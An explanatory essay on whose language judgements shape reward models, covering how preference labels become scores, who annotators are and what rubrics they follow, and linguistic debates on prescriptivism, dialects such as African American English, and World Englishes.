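# Whose judgements of language should train reward models: prescriptive experts or everyday speakers

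## How preference labels are made and who makes them

Companies train chatbots first on large amounts of text and then, partly, on human choices. Paid workers called annotators read two candidate answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Each recorded pick is a preference label. A second model, the reward model, learns from the labels to score any answer, and its scores guide the chatbot's further training. Annotators react to an answer's wording as well as its content, so their taste in language affects how the chatbot writes. Whose taste it should be is open to dispute. The two candidates are prescriptive experts, such as teachers and editors, whose work is to uphold norms of correct usage, and everyday speakers, who use a language without teaching or policing it.

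Suppose a user types, "Why my phone battery dying so fast?" and an annotator has to choose between two chatbot answers that give the same advice. One begins "Your phone is probably running too many apps in the background", and the other begins with the same sentence but leaves out "is". The user writes African American English (AAE), a rule-governed variety that mainly Black Americans speak, and AAE speakers can leave out "is" in sentences like this.

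A language variety is any systematic form of a language, such as AAE or standard American English. A dialect is one kind of variety. The standard variety is the form that grammars and dictionaries codify and that schools and offices expect. Register is the level of formality that suits a situation, and it can change within one variety. "Excessive background activity is the likely cause" is more formal than the answer with "is" in it, but no more standard. Code-mixing means using two languages within one conversation or sentence. A user in Delhi might ask the same question as "Mere phone ki battery itni fast kyun drain ho rahi hai?", which uses the English words "phone", "battery", "fast" and "drain" within Hindi grammar.

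Different people might prefer different battery answers. An editor would put the "is" back. The user might like an answer in their own variety, or might find it strange, even mocking, when it comes from a machine. An annotator who has never lived among AAE speakers may take the missing verb for a typing error. Linguists and teachers argue about whether it is an error at all. The training data will contain the annotator's choice but not the reason for it.

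### From a pick to a score

The raw material is simple. As Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, a study of how reward models score AAE, describe it, each entry in a preference dataset holds a prompt, two completions and a mark on the one that the annotator preferred. To turn such marks into scores, developers commonly use a formula that statisticians call the Bradley-Terry model. Write rA and rB for the scores of answers A and B. Then

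P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

where P is the predicted chance that a judge picks A, and exp is the exponential function. Only the gap between the scores counts. With a gap of zero the formula gives 50%, with a gap of one 73%, with a gap of two 88% and with a gap of four 98%. Adding ten points to both answers changes nothing.

The reward model is usually a language model with an output layer that produces a single number. Training uses small batches of pairs. The model scores both answers in each pair, and the formula converts the gap between the scores into a predicted chance of the annotator's actual choice. The training procedure then adjusts the model's internal weights to raise that chance. It does this by minimising the negative logarithm of the chance, which penalises a confident wrong prediction much more than a hesitant one. Suppose the model initially gives the two battery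 answers equal scores and the annotator picks the one with "is". The predicted chance was 50%, so the procedure adjusts the weights to raise the standard answer's score relative to the other's.

One such pair has very little effect. But if eight in ten annotators pick the standard answer over many pairs that differ only in grammar, the reward gap that best fits those labels is the natural logarithm of 80/20, or about 1.4. Because the same weights score every text, the gap can carry over to answers about rent or diabetes that no annotator compared.

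Developers then use the score to train the chatbot. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the chatbot generates an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm, typically proximal policy optimisation, changes the chatbot's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model, because a chatbot trained on the score alone tends to produce odd, badly written text that still scores well. Nobody has to read the answers during this process. If the reward model reproduces a habit of the annotators, that habit also affects how the chatbot answers prompts they never read.

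Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the chatbot directly on the preference labels, without a separate reward model. It still scores each answer, using the model in training and a frozen copy from the start of training. The score is the logarithm of the answer's probability under the model in training divided by its probability under the frozen copy. This score is multiplied by a constant and used in the same Bradley-Terry formula. DPO is much simpler than training a separate reward model, but the annotators' taste still shapes the chatbot because the labels are the same.

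Mire and colleagues, drawing on earlier work, also point out that a single preference label cannot capture several dimensions of quality at once. Two real answers seldom differ by only one word. One may be longer, better informed and more standard in its grammar, and an annotator who picks it for its information also rewards its grammar.

How much harm a bad label does depends on whether the other annotators share the fault. Suppose 90% of annotators would pick answer A if they paid attention. If one in ten clicks at random instead, A's share falls to 86% and the best-fitting reward gap shrinks from 2.2 to 1.8, but A still wins. If all the annotators learned at school to put back a missing "is", however, another hundred thousand labels from the same people would measure that habit more precisely without reducing it, so it matters who the annotators are.

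### Who the judges are

The best-documented early team had about 40 contractors, according to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), in which OpenAI introduced InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI found them on the freelancing site Upwork and through the data-labelling firm Scale AI. All had done well on a screening test. They wrote example answers to mostly English prompts and compared the outputs of different models. They worked from detailed written instructions and could ask the researchers questions in a shared chat room.

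These contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. If every pair of answers were equally contested, that figure would mean that each judge picked the more popular answer about 84% of the time, which corresponds to a gap of 1.6 between the scores. Real pairs vary, so this gives only a sense of scale. OpenAI also hired a second group from the same vendors, who produced no training data and did not sit the screening test. They agreed with one another 77.3% of the time, so the test probably doesn't explain why the judges were alike. The explanation may be the vendors, who supplied both groups, or the sort of person who looks for this work. Agreement among annotators is also no evidence that the people who use the chatbot would have made the same picks.

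Information about the wider workforce is rougher. The sociologist Antonio Casilli, of the Institut Polytechnique in Paris, interviewed "click workers" from 30 countries. He found that most are between 18 and 30 and live in low-wage countries, and that they earn little for their level of education, according to *Behind generative AI curtain is gruelling, low-paid human work* (2025), an AFP report carried by the Pakistani newspaper Dawn. One worker in the report, a Venezuelan living in Medellín, works for five platforms at 5 to 25 US cents a task. The findings cover all kinds of data labelling, including outlining wounds in crime-scene photographs, so they may not hold for preference annotators, who come from this larger pool. People in the pool are everyday speakers in the sense that nobody hired them to uphold rules of correct usage. However, they are not a sample of the chatbot's users,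 and many of those who judge English will have learned it largely at school, where they were taught the standard form.

Since about 2024 the companies have also sought specialists. Dawn reports that as chatbots improve, developers need people who can judge answers in mathematics, chemistry or less common languages, and that Scale AI's platform Outlier has offered $30 to $50 an hour for experts in biology, Malay and coding in Spanish. Nieman Lab's *Meet the journalists training AI models for Meta and OpenAI* (2025) found dozens of job postings from Scale AI, Appen and Data Annotation that listed journalists as preferred candidates, often alongside editors, copy editors and technical writers. A Scale AI spokesperson said that journalists do well at the work "largely because of their writing and text comprehension skills". Carla McCanna, who had just finished a master's degree in journalism,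 worked nearly full-time for Outlier at about $35 an hour. Casilli's *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)* (2025) reposts a Guardian investigation that opens with a technical writer from Texas who took a job as a "writing analyst" and found that the work was rating and moderating AI output, some of it from Google's Gemini.

A copy editor is a prescriptive expert in the plainest sense. Most journalists are not, but they have spent years writing to a house style. To this extent, the companies now hire people who already have prescriptive expertise instead of training ordinary people in it.

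The recruiters also look beyond English. Nieman Lab found postings for fact checkers who speak Thai, Dutch, Hindi or Swedish, and for "Spanish (Mexico)" and "French (Canada)". Each of these has its own newspapers and schoolbooks. A fact checker for Mexican Spanish is likely to apply the standard of Mexico City rather than that of Madrid. This helps Mexican users, but it helps less when their everyday Spanish differs from that of the newspapers.

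The most detailed recent account is Cox's (2026) *Inside 'Project Lily'*, which draws on leaked documents and reports that OpenAI has hundreds of contractors who read real ChatGPT conversations. A contractor picks a task from a dashboard and reads the user's prompt, sometimes below a summary of what the user has asked before and where they may live. The contractor writes down what the user seems to want, and then rates a set of replies generated by ChatGPT. A contractor who does not speak the language variety of the prompt can misread the request when writing down what the user wants, and a reply that met the actual request will then look worse than one that didn't.

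Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Has Hundreds of Contractors Reading Your ChatGPT Chats Under 'Project Lily'* (2026), which relays the same reporting, puts the pay at more than $50 an hour for work that one reviewer found "very rote". Other OpenAI projects are far larger. In *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) reports obtaining an internal document that mentions more than ten thousand contractors. Two of the three OpenAI contractors who spoke to Cox worked through Mercor, whose spokesperson called its workers "experts" hired for "their expertise and judgement", without specifying what they are expert in. Constantin (2026), in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*, reported that Anthropic also uses human review for users who opt in, and that Google tells Gemini users that people review some saved chats.

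### What the judges are told

Labellers are selected before they are instructed, and the selection already favours a certain kind of reader. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) reports that labellers at the time were expected to have a decent level of education and "excellent proficiency in English", and that OpenAI screened its InstructGPT candidates by how closely they agreed with the company's researchers. If the battery answers had been an item on such a test, and the researchers had marked the standard answer as better, a candidate who chose the other would have lost the point. I doubt that many test items depended on dialect, so I would not give this mechanism much weight.

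The demand for "excellent" English probably has a greater effect, because the teachers, examiners and others who certify English as excellent certify the standard variety.

The rubrics, the written lists of criteria that annotators rate by, can then explicitly include grammar and tone. Eliza Partika, a freelance journalist in California, described this kind of work on Outlier to Nieman Lab. When a user had asked for a cover letter, Partika checked that it drew on the right experience, "made grammatical sense" and had the proper tone. Hardly anyone would object to these criteria for a cover letter, since the applicant needs the standard variety. But an annotator who applies them to the battery question will mark down the AAE answer.

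Ugwuanyi (2026), in *AI systems and the reproduction of (standard) language ideologies in World Englishes*, says this is normal. According to Ugwuanyi, companies typically tell annotators to prioritise correctness, accuracy and consistency, which in practice promotes standard English. Ugwuanyi traces these priorities to standard language ideology, the belief that the standard variety is inherently better than the others. The paper also takes up Erfani's argument that annotators come to absorb the system's idea of good language even when it counts against the way they themselves speak. Partika's rubric fits this account, but Ugwuanyi describes the instructions only in general terms, without quoting a company's guideline, and one freelancer's cover letters are not enough evidence to establish what the industry does.

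The guidance from Project Lily is closer to a good magazine editor's taste than to schoolroom grammar. One guide that Cox quotes calls for a style that is "clear, natural and appropriately warm". Contractors look out for "AI-speak", condescension, emojis and flattery, according to Tech Times UK, and the chatbot may not pretend to a human life with a phrase like "as a chef, I like to...". Contractors and users may disagree about what is "natural", because an answer that omits "is" can sound natural to a user but look like a misprint to a contractor. Tech Times UK also reports that the project does not grade accuracy beyond flagging obvious mistakes, although the guide calls for accurate help. If that is right, much of what these ratings measure is style.

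One reviewer said the rules of Project Lily change constantly and often conflict. An AI trainer who wrote about the job for the New Zealand magazine The Spinoff recalled instructions that changed "sometimes drastically, always without warning", and a supervisor who often knew as little as the team did. Annotators who can't rely on the guideline have to use their own sense of good English, which for most people who went to school includes the rules they were taught there.

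A second layer of contractors checks the work of the first. A document that Cox obtained forbids these reviewers from using AI, "including Grammarly and AI translation", so they have to judge grammar themselves. They also look for annotators who let a chatbot do the work. They go by repetitive words, AI-style punctuation and suspiciously quick work, and they must not tell the annotator what made them suspicious. Such cues could mislead them about some human writers. Ugwuanyi recounts how people came to treat the word "delve" as a sign of ChatGPT, and how Nigerians replied that they had learned such words at school and used them in formal writing long before. A reviewer with the same prejudice could mistake a Nigerian annotator's comments for a machine's, though this is conjecture.

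Some labels are worthless because the annotator doesn't try to pick the better answer. A contractor who had worked for several AI companies told Cox that they either chose at random or deliberately picked the worst answer. In the example of the 90% majority, if one annotator in ten deliberately picked the worse answer, A's share would fall to 82%, twice the drop that random clicking would cause. This is a problem for the developer, but it does not favour one language variety over another.

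Selection and instruction together blur the line between prescriptive experts and everyday speakers. Many annotators are everyday speakers by occupation, but they have passed a filter for educated English, they rate by somebody else's criteria, and a reviewer may check their work. Their labels are therefore poor evidence of what everyday speakers like when left to themselves, and closer to evidence of what everyday speakers believe a demanding reader would want. The case for this is fairly good for English-language work up to 2025 and weaker for Project Lily, where annotators are instructed to look for warmth and naturalness.

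Preference labelling would be easier to judge if the companies published more about it. OpenAI's 2022 paper included appendices on its labellers' demographics and instructions, but four years later the public learned of the company's instructions from a leak. Mire and colleagues found little information about who annotates most reward datasets, apart from some documentation of open datasets, technical reports and general surveys of crowd work. Constantin reported that when a reporter asked OpenAI where it tells users that people may read their chats, the company did not answer, and pointed to a help page only after the article had appeared. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not appear to have publicly disclosed which language varieties the annotators of their current models speak, or whether annotators should reward an answer in the user's own variety.

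### When the judge is a model

Developers also use language models as judges. The judge model receives the prompt, the candidate answers and a rubric, and developers can train on its verdict as they would on a human label. Some preference data involve no verdict. RewardBench is a collection of answer pairs for testing reward models. Mire and colleagues explain that some of its preferences come from how the pairs were built, with a stronger model's answer labelled as chosen and a weaker model's as rejected. This means the stronger model's English is preferred by default.

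People still write the rubrics, and a judge model may not apply them as written. In *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) tested whether judge models apply a rule the same way alone and within a longer set. In one example, a chatbot encourages a parent to give a 10-year-old melatonin for sleep. Claude Haiku 5.5 found a violation when given only the rule against regulated advice, but found none when given OpenAI's Model Spec, the long document that contains this rule and sets out how OpenAI's models should behave. Inconsistent judgements nearly always erred towards leniency, and in every model tested the inconsistency grew with the size of the ruleset. Prompting the judge to reason in a structured way did not reliably reduce the inconsistency, but training the judge further and clarifying the rules did.

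The experiment concerned broken rules, not dialect or the choice between two answers, but it bears on an obvious remedy. A developer could add a line to the rubric telling the judge model not to mark an answer down for using the user's own variety. That might well work if it were the only rule, but the model would be more likely to miss it among several hundred. Its judgement of the battery answers would then depend on whatever preferences it had acquired in its own training.

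## What makes a sentence correct

A person or model judging the battery answers needs some idea of what a mistake is before marking one down for grammar. People tend to confuse the question of what rules AAE speakers follow when they leave out "is" with the question of how a chatbot ought to write. The first calls for a description of the rules speakers follow, and the second calls for a prescription for how people or machines ought to write.

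African American English (AAE) has a fairly precise rule for leaving out "is". Speakers can generally omit it where speakers of standard English can shorten it to "'s". "Your phone's probably running too many apps" is fine in standard English, and "Your phone probably running too many apps" is fine in AAE. Standard English speakers don't shorten "is" at the end of "I don't know where my phone is", and AAE speakers don't leave it out there. Someone who was merely careless with verbs would drop it in both sentences.

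An editor can accept that African American English (AAE) has a rule for leaving out "is" and still restore the word in a bank's letter. A linguist who describes the rule isn't recommending it for such letters. The two disagree only if the editor also claims that AAE has no grammar, or if the linguist also claims that the bank should have left the letter alone.

Academic linguists mostly describe language, though outsiders often assume they police grammar. As Barber and Stainton explain in *Linguistic Prescriptivism* (2021), linguistics students learn the faults of prescriptive grammars in their first semester, and from then on they treat pronouncements about correctness, if at all, as data about people's attitudes. Teachers, editors, examiners and, in some countries, language academies do police grammar. The Académie française, for example, promotes "ordinateur" so that French speakers won't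 say "computer". Dictionaries fall somewhere in between, because lexicographers at Merriam-Webster and Oxford add words that people already use, but readers consult the dictionary to find out what they are allowed to say.

In exceptional cases, linguists prescribe rules that everyday speakers reject. Governments in the German-speaking countries commissioned linguists to devise the spelling reform of 1996. Two years later, 56.4% of voters in a referendum in the state of Schleswig-Holstein voted to keep the old rules, but the state parliament overrode the result.

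A company that advertises for "language experts" could therefore hire people with opposite habits. A copy editor would correct the battery answer, while a descriptive linguist would probably ask who will read it.

### Four things that people call errors

A slip is something the writer would correct on rereading. Almost anyone who typed "You battery is old", for example, would change "You" to "Your".

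A form that belongs to another variety differs from a slip because the writer would stand by it. If other people in the community use it in the same way and with the same restrictions, as AAE speakers do when they leave out "is", that is evidence that it isn't a slip.

A sentence can also be grammatical in every variety and still have the wrong register. Barber and Stainton mention a student who writes "Hey bud!" at the start of an email to a professor he has never met.

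Finally, some sentences break only a rule that somebody invented. In the seventeenth century, the poet John Dryden decided it was an error to strand a preposition, as in "Who'd you buy it for?". He criticized both the playwright Ben Jonson and himself for doing this. He probably based the rule on Latin, where a preposition has to come before its noun. Barber and Stainton ask why English speakers should follow either Latin or Dryden.

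Habitual "be" is a clear example of a form from another variety. In African American English (AAE), "My phone be dying" means that the phone keeps dying, while "My phone dying" means that it is dying now. Standard English needs an extra word such as "always" to make this distinction. An annotator who reads "be" as a mistaken "is" will think the phone is dying now, and may then prefer an answer to a question the user didn't ask. AAE speakers also recognize errors in the use of "be". "My phone be dying right now" sounds wrong to them because habitual "be" doesn't fit a single moment. An annotator who treats every "be" as a mistake can't tell a good AAE sentence from a poor imitation.

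In Indian English, "prepone" is the opposite of "postpone", as in "Can we prepone the meeting to Tuesday?" Indians use it in offices as well as among friends, so it isn't a matter of register. An editor in London would strike it out. Some Indian teachers also discourage it, so even within one country it isn't always clear whether a usage is a local standard or a local habit.

"Between you and I" is harder to classify. Standard grammar requires "me" after a preposition, but people who say "between you and I" don't say "for I", so they aren't simply confused about the pronoun. One common explanation is that children whose teachers change "John and me are married" to "John and I are married" learn to avoid "and me" everywhere. If so, prescription helped to produce a form that prescriptivists now condemn. But such teaching can't be the whole explanation, since a character in *The Merchant of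 Venice* writes the phrase in a letter. Barber and Stainton defend "John and me are married" by pointing to French, where the correct sentence is "John et moi sommes mariés", which shows that a pronoun in a pair needn't take the form it would take alone.

By the same reasoning, "between you and I" isn't illogical, but it still isn't acceptable in edited prose, where editors change it. It can be a slip by a writer who would correct it if they noticed it, or a settled habit of one who wouldn't. An annotator can't tell which from the text.

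Nineteenth-century grammar books spread an invented rule against split infinitives such as "to boldly go". Obeying it can make a sentence worse. In "Engineers hope to more than double battery life", "more than" can't go anywhere else. The split infinitive doesn't make this sentence harder to understand, so an annotator can't justify marking it down on grounds of clarity.

Invented rules can still matter if enough people believe in them. Barber and Stainton compare them to table manners. The choice of which knife goes with the fish is arbitrary, but once a custom is legitimately established, breaking it on purpose can be rude. If a law firm's clients all disliked split infinitives, their dislike would be a reason for its chatbot to avoid them, but that reason would not carry over to other users.

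A reward model should score slips lower almost everywhere, but a split infinitive seldom deserves any penalty. A form from another variety, or an informal tone, may suit one user but not another. If annotators reject all of these alike, the reward model has little chance of learning the difference.

### What a standard is good for

Barber and Stainton argue on practical grounds that people need a common standard and that current practice is the sensible default, so people should respect current practice, other things being equal. Their example is "billion", which used to mean a million million in Britain and a thousand million in the United States. A reader who guessed the writer's nationality wrong was off by a factor of a thousand. The world benefited from settling on one meaning, and it hardly matters that it was the American one.

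A second argument concerns stability. The philosopher Michael Dummett, who wrote a style guide for students, feared that English was changing so fast that people would become unable to read Hume and Berkeley. Barber and Stainton reply that languages have always changed and that a useful distinction usually survives or finds a replacement. If "begging the question" comes to mean raising a question, people can still say "circular reasoning". Still, a more modest version of Dummett's worry seems right. Most people can read a newspaper from a century ago without special training, and settled spelling and grammar are probably part of the reason.

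A standard also gives teachers something definite to teach. Dictionaries and grammars already set it out, so two teachers who have never met can mark the same essay in much the same way. It also helps a developer who wants thousands of contractors to apply one rubric, since few non-standard varieties have reference books that a contractor could consult. Defenders of the standard often add that it helps people get jobs and schooling, but that claim is more contested.

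These are good reasons to have a standard, but they would apply equally to any variety that enough people had learned. Standard language ideology is a stronger claim about the standard, and it needs its own arguments. Two books that Ugwuanyi draws on reject it. Rosina Lippi-Green calls it the "myth of the standard language". James and Lesley Milroy argue that political, economic and ideological forces drive standardisation, and that languages do not naturally evolve towards it. On their account, standard American English owes its standing to American society, not to the quality of its grammar.

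People who think standard English is superior often appeal to logic. The British journalist Simon Heffer calls the double negative, as in "That ain't no bird", an offence against logic. Barber and Stainton answer that English is not a system of formal proof. If it were, "Jaime can't run" could mean that Jaime is able to not run. An appeal to beauty is no stronger. Barber and Stainton agree that some styles are finer than others and praise Martin Luther King's, but one of their examples of ugly language is management-speak, most of which is fully standard English.

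They also distrust usage guides for mixing advice to write clearly and briefly with rules that only show who had the right schooling. British spelling, for example, distinguishes the noun "practice" from the verb "practise". Americans write "practice" for both and nobody misunderstands them, but a British applicant who mixes them up may be turned down for a job. Because the guides present both kinds of advice together, anyone who objects to the spelling rule seems to be objecting to clarity as well.

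A standard, like the rule of driving on the left, is useful because everyone follows it, and a different one could work just as well. But a standard is less fair than the driving rule. Every driver finds the left equally easy to learn, while the standard is close to what some children speak at home and far from what others do. As Barber and Stainton note, only people outside the favoured group have to "remediate" their speech.

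### Quirk, Kachru and English worldwide

A learner's mistake doesn't fit well under any of the four kinds of error. A beginner who writes "He sleep is quiet no" won't take it back on rereading, and no community talks that way. Normally this causes no trouble, because the learner welcomes the correction. But if millions of people in one country make the same "mistake" and their children learn it from them, it is much less obviously a mistake. The linguists Randolph Quirk and Braj Kachru argued over this in the magazine *English Today* in 1990 and 1991.

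Quirk was one of Britain's leading descriptive grammarians, and as Bolton recounts in *World Englishes Today*, he wrote in 1962 that there is "no single 'correct' English". By the mid-1980s he had changed his emphasis. He held that foreign learners need English for a fairly narrow range of purposes and that "a single monochrome standard form" would serve them well.

David Crystal, another British linguist, gave an early reply to Quirk's paper at a British Council conference in London in 1984. In *Commentator 2*, Crystal agreed that standard English was the central issue, but thought that Quirk had left out its social side. A teacher who tells a child not to write "ain't" because it isn't standard English has identified the problem without explaining it. If the child asks why standard English is necessary, the teacher has to talk about exams, jobs and professions. Social factors also matter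 between countries. Crystal imagined asking people to complete the sentence "If he speaks English, he must be...", and expected answers ranging from "well-educated" to "one of the oppressors". He also questioned Quirk's claim that English "works pretty well" around the world.

Quirk went further in a 1988 lecture to language teachers in Japan. Quirk (1989), in *Language varieties and standard language*, called it "dangerously mistaken" to see learners' errors as signs of new varieties of English, especially when teachers then gave up standard English as their model. He argued that their pupils would lose access to international communication. Choe and Lee (2024), in *Which English to teach?*, report that he wanted schools to teach only native standard varieties, and that he was "not aware of there being any institutionalized nonnative varieties".

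*English Today* printed the lecture in January 1990 and Kachru's reply, *Liberation linguistics and the Quirk Concern*, in 1991. Kachru's work centred on what he called the Outer Circle, countries such as India and Nigeria where English is a second language with an established place in public life. According to Choe and Lee, he argued that languages always vary where they come into contact with others, so the Englishes of the Outer Circle are not substandard or deficient. He also argued that schools there should teach local varieties, which reflect the pupils' own language and culture.

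The magazine's editors introduced the reply in *Its name is legion* and wondered whether the field was splitting into "standard bearers" and "liberation linguists". Quirk answered in a letter that July. In the same issue, as the editor, Tom McArthur, noted in *Invited into every school and home* (1991), the linguist John Algeo stressed how far terms like "variety" and "British English" are fictions. If Algeo was right, it is inconsistent to demand proof that Indian English exists but not that British English does.

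Kachru has the stronger case on the factual part of the dispute. A variety is institutionalised if schools, newspapers, courts and writers keep it in use. Bolton notes that in 1983 the linguist Teodoro Llamzon proposed criteria for recognising new varieties, including a literature of their own, and that India, Singapore and the Philippines had creative writing in English dating back to colonial times. Quirk's remark was doubtful when he made it and has since become less plausible. McArthur's *World English and world Englishes* (2001) listed the Philippines beside Australia and Canada among the countries whose own standard Englishes were becoming more prominent.

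McArthur also observed that the British and American print standards work so well side by side that they amount to a "dual standard". International communication in English therefore works without the single form that Quirk recommended. However, the two standards are very similar, so their success doesn't show that twenty standards that differ more would work as well.

The rest of the dispute is about what pupils ought to learn, and evidence that Indian English exists can't settle that. A pupil in Pune might speak a perfectly good variety of English and still want another for dealing with people in Toronto. Quirk's case rests on access, so it depends on whom pupils need to communicate with. Choe and Lee cite later work by the linguist Andy Kirkpatrick on Southeast Asia, where people from different countries use English as a common second language. Kirkpatrick thinks schools there should prepare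 pupils for multilingual settings and let them keep their own grammar and pronunciation. If a Thai engineer mostly writes to Vietnamese and Indonesian colleagues, London norms may not help much.

Crystal suggested a compromise in 1988, which McArthur quotes. People may come to need two standard Englishes, one for national and local identity and one for the rest of the world, much as speakers in some societies already use one variety at home and another in formal settings. This is the most useful of the three positions for a chatbot. Quirk's view implies that an annotator should mark down "prepone" wherever it appears, while Kachru's implies that it is good English in India. Crystal's view requires the annotator to know whether the email the chatbot is drafting will go to Pune or to Toronto.

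### Everyone prescribes

In *Verbal Hygiene*, first published in 1995, the British linguist Deborah Cameron gives reasons to doubt that a developer could get neutral labels by hiring descriptive linguists, even though they don't rank varieties. Cameron uses "verbal hygiene" to mean everything people do to "clean up" language so that it comes closer to their ideals, whether of beauty, truth, efficiency or good manners. As Watanabe explains in a review of the book (2013), Cameron counts old-fashioned prescriptivism as only one type of verbal hygiene. Newspaper house styles, campaigns against sexist language and courses that teach women to speak more "effectively" at work also count. Cameron thinks verbal hygiene is neither right nor wrong in itself and comes with having a language at all.

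Cameron argues that linguists express norms too, since "leave your language alone" is advice about how to treat language. Barber and Stainton make the same point about a 1950 book by the linguist Robert Hall, which had that advice as its title. They add that saying people may split infinitives is just as normative as saying they may not.

James Milroy objected in a 1997 review that this was unfair to linguistics, because linguists have very diverse interests and most of them neither make norms nor want to advise the public. Milroy has a point about the work itself, since a phonetician prescribes nothing by measuring vowels. But the same phonetician marks student essays and corrects a foreign colleague's draft. Barber and Stainton note that descriptivists issue corrections all the time, though not the same ones as prescriptivists.

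The evidence that *everyone* does this is weaker. Watanabe points out that although Cameron is interested in the public's concerns, many of Cameron's examples come from editors, columnists, politicians and other people who publish their opinions. Busse, Möhlig-Falke and colleagues (2017), in *Critique of language norms in English*, also hold that competent speakers continually evaluate the language they hear, but they cite Cameron for it, so they add little independent support. Cameron's claim is therefore well supported for prescriptive experts, fairly well supported for linguists, and plausible but less well supported for everyday speakers.

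Labelling preferences is a prescriptive job, even for someone who doesn't take a prescriptive view of language. A linguist who studies AAE can record that some speakers leave out "is" without judging whether they should. As an annotator, the same linguist has to pick one of the two battery answers, and the developer will use that pick to change what a chatbot writes. Linguists may still make better annotators than editors do for some purposes, since they are less likely to mistake a form from another variety of English for an error, but they can't do the job without a view on how a chatbot should write.

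### From usage to a norm

Suppose a survey found that nine in ten AAE speakers in Atlanta leave out "is" when they text their friends. That would be useful to know, but a developer who wanted to serve those users would still have to decide what the chatbot is for. If it should write as its users do, it should often leave out the verb. If it should write answers that users can forward to a landlord or a doctor, it should probably keep the verb. If it should write whatever users would choose, the developer needs a different survey that asks what they want from a chatbot.

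Barber and Stainton's argument for a common standard has this structure too. "Current practice is X" describes usage, and it supports the conclusion that people should respect X only if we add the premise that people need a standard. Someone who rejects that premise for private chats with a machine can accept every fact about usage and still reject the conclusion.

A developer can't avoid the decision by refusing to prescribe. Barber and Stainton consider a libertarian who holds that no variety is better than another and that the authorities should therefore leave language to individual choice. This would rule out measures like Quebec's Law 101, which helped stop English from taking over by requiring immigrants' children to attend French-language schools and making French prominent on shop signs. Where one language is much stronger than its neighbours, not intervening favours the stronger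 one. Something similar is likely with chatbots. If the rubric doesn't address varieties, the outcome depends on the training text and the annotators' schooling, which both lean towards the standard variety.

Descriptive work is still essential, because many prescriptions rest on false beliefs about usage. An annotator is wrong to reject "prepone" on the grounds that no such word exists, but could have a sound reason to reject it if the reader is in Toronto and may not know it. Barber and Stainton compare linguistics to epidemiology, in which researchers can find out how a virus spreads without telling a government how much to sacrifice to stop it.

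The dispute over "delve" shows that data on who uses a word doesn't settle whether a chatbot should use it less. A Guardian journalist wrote in 2024 that "delve" is much more common in Nigerian business English than in British or American English, and suggested that African annotators had passed it on to ChatGPT. Ugwuanyi checked a large collection of online news and found that writers in Malaysia, Hong Kong and India were among the heaviest users of "delve into", while Nigeria and Ghana were not at the top. This suggests that the word isn't distinctively Nigerian, though Nigerians may still use it more than the British do.

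The same data show a problem with letting usage set the norm. From 2018 to 2022, "delve into" appeared about 1.5 to 1.7 times per million words. In 2023, as people took up chatbots for writing, this rose to 4.7, and it was still 4.4 in 2024. Ugwuanyi says only that the timing is consistent with an effect of AI writing tools. But if chatbots did cause much of the rise, a developer who tuned a new model to match recent usage would partly be copying older models.

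## What language experts judge better than other speakers

Suppose a chatbot answers the battery question with "Your phone been running too many apps, so close them all every hour." An electronics engineer would object to the advice, because phones suspend apps in the background, and reopening an app usually takes more power than leaving it suspended. An editor would change "been running" to "has been running". A linguist who knows AAE only from research would recognise the sentence as good AAE with two possible meanings. If "been" is unstressed, the sentence means much the same as the editor's version. If "been" is stressed, it means the phone started running the apps a long time ago and still is. A linguist who grew up speaking AAE would know this too, and could also say whether anyone would type the sentence.

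An engineer is a subject specialist, like the biologists Outlier recruits, and has no more authority over a verb than any other reader. An editor, like a teacher, knows the codified standard and has practice in making a text work for its readers. A descriptive linguist knows which rules speakers follow and how to test for them, but has a native speaker's intuitions only about a variety they grew up with. A preference label doesn't record which of these skills the annotator used.

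### Linguists and untrained speakers

For decades, linguists who study sentence structure have built theories on acceptability judgements, speakers' verdicts on whether a sentence sounds possible in their variety of the language. The speaker was often the linguist who wrote the article, perhaps with a few colleagues. N. J. Spencer tested this practice in 1973 by showing 150 example sentences from six linguists' articles to 65 native speakers, 22 of whom knew some linguistics. The speakers agreed among themselves on about 80% of the sentences but agreed with the linguists on only half.

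Dąbrowska (2010) points out in *Naive v. expert intuitions* that each published verdict came from one person, and that individual judgements are less reliable than a group's average. Spencer may therefore have measured the unreliability of single judges as much as any difference between linguists and other people.

Dąbrowska compared 38 linguists with 38 untrained speakers. The linguists were native speakers of English recruited from British universities and a British conference, and the untrained speakers were students of English literature at Newcastle. Both groups rated 72 sentences from 1 ("very bad") to 5 ("fine"). Dąbrowska instructed the linguists to go by intuition and ignore what they had learned as linguists, which several found extremely difficult.

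Both groups liked questions such as "What do you think the witness will say if they don't intervene?", which the linguists rated 4.93 on average and the students 4.31. They disagreed more about questions such as "What would Claire believe that Jo thinks he said at the court hearing?", which standard accounts of English grammar allow but hardly anyone would say. The linguists rated these 3.95 and the students 2.54. The students gave almost the same rating, 2.50, to a type that linguists class as ungrammatical, but the linguists rated that type at 2.28, far lower than the questions like the one about Claire.

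One possible reason is that linguists see more questions like these. Among 423 questions of this general kind from recorded British speech, Dąbrowska found none that crossed two or more clause boundaries, as the one about Claire does. In linguistics books, 9% of the examples did. Linguists may also believe that if a rule allows one sentence, it must allow every other sentence with the same structure. The experiment can't show which explanation is right, and the linguists were also older and had more degrees than the students.

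Which group judged better depends on what the judgement is for. The linguists may be right that English grammar permits the question about Claire, though this is open to dispute, since Dąbrowska suspects that ordinary speakers build such questions from ready-made frames like "What do you think...?" The students' rating is more useful to a developer deciding whether a chatbot should write the sentence, because users will stumble over it too, even if it is grammatical.

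Expertise can also make people less sensitive to odd sentences. Generative linguists have for decades discussed sentences like "What did Claire make the claim that she read in a book?" as examples of what English forbids, yet they rated them higher than other linguists did. They may have got used to them. In an earlier experiment that Dąbrowska cites, untrained participants also became more tolerant of such sentences after reading several, though another experiment found no such change. If repetition has this effect, annotators who read chatbot prose all day may stop noticing what is odd about it.

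### Easy sentences and doubtful ones

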